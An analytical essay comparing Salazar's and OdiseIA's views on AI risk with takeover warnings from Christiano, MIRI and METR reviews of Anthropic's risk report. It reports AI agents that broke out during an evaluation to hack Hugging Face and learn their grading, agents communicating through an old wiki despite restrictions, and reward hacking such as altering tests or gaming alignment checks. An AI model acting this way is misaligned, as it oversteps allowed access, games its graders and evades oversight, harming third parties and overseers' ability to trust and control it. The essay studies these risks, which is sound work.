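Salazar's warning puts the burden on users to remember what they are talking to. Her advice may help an adult who is growing fond of a chatbot, but it offers much less protection to a child or to someone in the middle of a delusion. An essay in TELOS explains that the European AI law requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. That isn't enough either, since Kondo knew that Miku was a hologram.

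### Prejudice, ranking and a change of emphasis

In its notice of the robot book, Fundación Pablo VI remarked that fears of some of these harms often rest on prejudice. The remark is the foundation's own, though it could give the impression that Salazar once dismissed the harms. Salazar herself said that the transition might be "a gentle stroll" instead of causing a social rift if somebody explained the advantages and drawbacks to citizens without jargon. She did complain of public prejudice in the robot essay, so the foundation was close to her general view. But in her paper with Benjamins, which she was researching in 2018, she treats lost privacy as a real problem and mass unemployment as a real possibility.

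Salazar gives present harms more of her attention than distant ones, but that doesn't mean she ranks them higher. In these works she never weighs bias or privacy against extinction. When the question of humanity's survival came up in September 2026, the answer Casado reported was about climate change and health crises, which are also global dangers, not about whether biased algorithms matter more.

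Her emphasis has shifted more clearly on timing. In the 2020 paper, she and Benjamins wrote that societies should deal with the seven challenges "before AI is massively applied", although they expected more gain than loss from the technology. This is closer to the pause letter's reasoning than anything she is known to have said since. In the guide, they still told readers that a problem might have a better solution without AI, and that developers should replace "I can" with "should I?". By late 2023 she was saying that companies had no option but to use AI, and in October 2026 OdiseIA said the same of everyone. She still proposes education, human oversight, ethical design and regulation, but now for a technology that is already in mass use, with most of the seven challenges unsolved.

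## Where Salazar and those who warn of catastrophe disagree

In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He once led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He has recently joined OpenAI's board, but he speaks as a private citizen in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview. He used to be more optimistic. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that the technology would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

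Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover. AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", as humans do today, and anybody who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would be reasonably likely to die during the takeover or soon after. Even if nobody died, he would regard it as the end of human self-determination, so a takeover is an existential risk whether or not it kills everyone.

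If companies develop AI as fast as they can, he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip". He told Patel that the risk over the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%. These are personal judgements, with no record of past takeovers to check them against. Other AI researchers have given similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk of human extinction "not unreasonable", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

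In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the most pessimistic view, that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that AI ability will not stop at the human level, that systems far beyond that level will very probably pursue goals, and that with present methods those goals will very probably be wrong. In their view, a system that pursued the wrong goals and could outdo people at science and war would be lethal, so they expect building one with anything like today's methods to end in extinction.

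Salazar doesn't dispute the first step, since she has said that AI is advancing exponentially. But her case depends on people being able to keep the final decision for as long as they want it, and Christiano describes a situation in which they lose it against their wishes.

Christiano and the other critics cited here were addressing AI companies, governments or the public, not Salazar. They were objecting to a view she shares with many others, so applying their objections to her own arguments is an inference.

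### How likely is loss of control?

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a recent incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions.

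An agent is a system that acts with little supervision. Alicia Ortiz de Zárate, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, told Mayo that agents have much more autonomy than the generative AI people are used to, and that the extinction debate is about agents. This matters for Salazar's argument because her usual examples are systems that recommend something, such as a diagnosis, which a person can accept or reject. With an agent, people keep the final decision only if somebody has set it up to stop for approval.

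METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has made one of the few outside checks on how dangerous present systems are. In October, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Anthropic had argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

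Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and was subject to the company's veto, though Anthropic removed nothing.

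This supports the sceptics about the models of July 2026, but much less about later models, because safety that comes from limited capability disappears as models become more capable. Anthropic itself lists sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Christiano expects that process to produce systems that people can't control.

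Cristian Canton, who used to lead AI work at Meta and now directs AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, is among the Spanish experts who doubt that AI will cause human extinction. He told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, that AI is not going to kill us all and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, similarly worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others.

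Canton could be right about extinction even if Christiano is right about takeover, since Christiano doesn't claim that everyone would die. A serious risk of misuse also doesn't make loss of control less likely. Canton's emphasis on misuse does fit Salazar's work with Benjamins, which puts deliberate misuse in its own group but has no group for loss of control.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who give a fuller sceptical reply, see the incidents primarily as failures of security. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability if companies invest in it. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which is a large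 concession because their optimism depends on companies doing so.

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that we have some protection because the reliability of today's agents lags far behind their capability, but he doesn't expect that to last. He worries most about how people will rebuild their work around AI to make it reliable. This is close to the warning in Salazar and Benjamins's guide that people who hand over too many decisions become easy to dominate.

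Present methods cannot easily settle any of this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and notes that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to game them. Christiano's 10% estimate and confident assurances that people will stay in charge could therefore both be badly wrong. The evidence supports Salazar's confidence more for the systems of mid-2026 than for those companies are building now.

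### Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many people who put present-day harms first say that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. *Nature* told its readers in a 2023 editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a passage that the paper *Big bang, low bar* takes as its starting point. Salazar and OdiseIA have had a slightly different worry, that fear paralyses people and delays the benefits of AI.

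Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks. Another read five about immediate risks such as bias, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect participants' answers.

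Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on the scale. A dash means the experiment did not use that scale.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
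| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the results marked with an asterisk are statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, and in February they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Only the fall of 0.42 in May favours the distraction claim. It narrowly missed significance (corrected p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), but it did not reappear in the larger experiment in June.

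Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. The paper's title is a little too strong, since its results section reports only a lack of "consistent evidence" for distraction. Still, if frightening headlines made people much less worried about bias or lost jobs, experiments this large should have detected it.

A reader can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time and a newspaper has limited space. Asking people for their opinions straight after they read five headlines therefore can't test whether talk of catastrophe delays laws, as *El País* suspected in 2023, nor can it test Salazar's worry about paralysis. For ordinary readers, though, the two kinds of concern seem compatible, and Gilardi says in remarks published by the University of Zurich that the debate should not be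 "either-or".

### Is doing without AI the greater danger?

Salazar's September headline was that humanity will disappear if it fails to make use of AI. Taken literally, this is too strong. Climate change can kill very many people through heat, hunger and displacement, but mainstream projections don't include human extinction. The worst past pandemics also fell far short of it. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, and the survivors rebuilt. A pathogen designed to be worse than natural ones is a more plausible threat to everyone.

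AI could make such a pathogen easier to produce. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" when it tested how much its models help people with biological weapons, and that it had blocked possible attempts at such misuse. Pandemics therefore count both for and against Salazar's argument, because the same general ability that speeds up work on a vaccine may also help an attacker.

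Salazar's point that better medicines and forecasts could save lives still stands. Whether it counts against a pause depends on which work would stop. Christiano wants laboratories to halt the research that improves their algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wants this "right now". He told Patel that the halt should last until companies can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

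Under that proposal, as under Amodei's, hospitals and climate scientists could keep using the AI they already have. Specialised tools, such as those that predict protein structures, don't need a new frontier model either. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, so developers can slow down without withdrawing AI from use. People would lose the extra help that better models would have given them in the meantime.

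That loss could still be large. Suppose, very generously, that a one-year delay meant losing AI that would have prevented every death in the world for a year. That would be about 60 million deaths, or roughly 0.7% of the people alive. The delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points. If a takeover would kill only one person in ten, the delay would have to cut the chance of a takeover by about 7 points, which is most of the 10% that Christiano gives for the coming year.

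The calculation leaves out future generations and the loss of self-determination, both of which are reasons to slow down. It also assumes that a slowdown would work, though a pause observed only by careful companies might achieve little. Still, it shows that the disagreement is largely about how likely a takeover is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million should side with Salazar, but someone who accepts even a fraction of Christiano's estimate probably shouldn't, unless they expect few deaths or little benefit from a pause. The benefits lost by slowing down can't settle the question without an estimate of the danger, and Salazar is not known to have given one.

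### Must people agree on values first?

OdiseIA wants human–human alignment to come first, but a machine can fail to follow values that nobody disputes.

Developers train a model partly by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the results, and making whatever scored well more likely in future. If the scoring is imperfect, as it usually is, the model can learn to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a model asked to write a working program might alter the test that checks the program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it was central to a warning Christiano gave in Toronto, which Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano said that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

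The Hugging Face break-in resembles this. OpenAI did not need an international debate on ethics to know that its agents shouldn't hack another company to find out about their grading. The break-in could have happened even if everyone involved had agreed on values. Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he told Patel that no current approach on its own has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

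Hubinger's view makes the problem look less hopeless at present. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current models to be fairly well aligned but was very worried about later ones. He wrote this before the incidents of 2026. If he was right, developers can already get a model to behave acceptably most of the time without worldwide agreement on values, so OdiseIA's order of work is not technically necessary.

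Agreement can change how companies behave. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how companies govern themselves, because OpenAI had not applied controls that already existed. Somebody has to agree on those rules and enforce them. This is probably the best defence of OdiseIA's idea, and it fits Salazar's long-standing demand for accountability better than a search for shared human values does.

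Even a complete technical solution would not settle whose intentions count, and most people could lose control of their future to a few others instead of to a machine. Preventing that is a political task, and the people who worry most about takeover have no technical substitute for it.

But it is hard to defend seeking agreement first. OdiseIA's summit is not until February 2027, and its study of work covers the years up to 2035. Christiano's three years end in November 2029, and he sees a real risk within six to twelve months. If he is even roughly right, engineers need to work on control while people are still deciding who should hold it.
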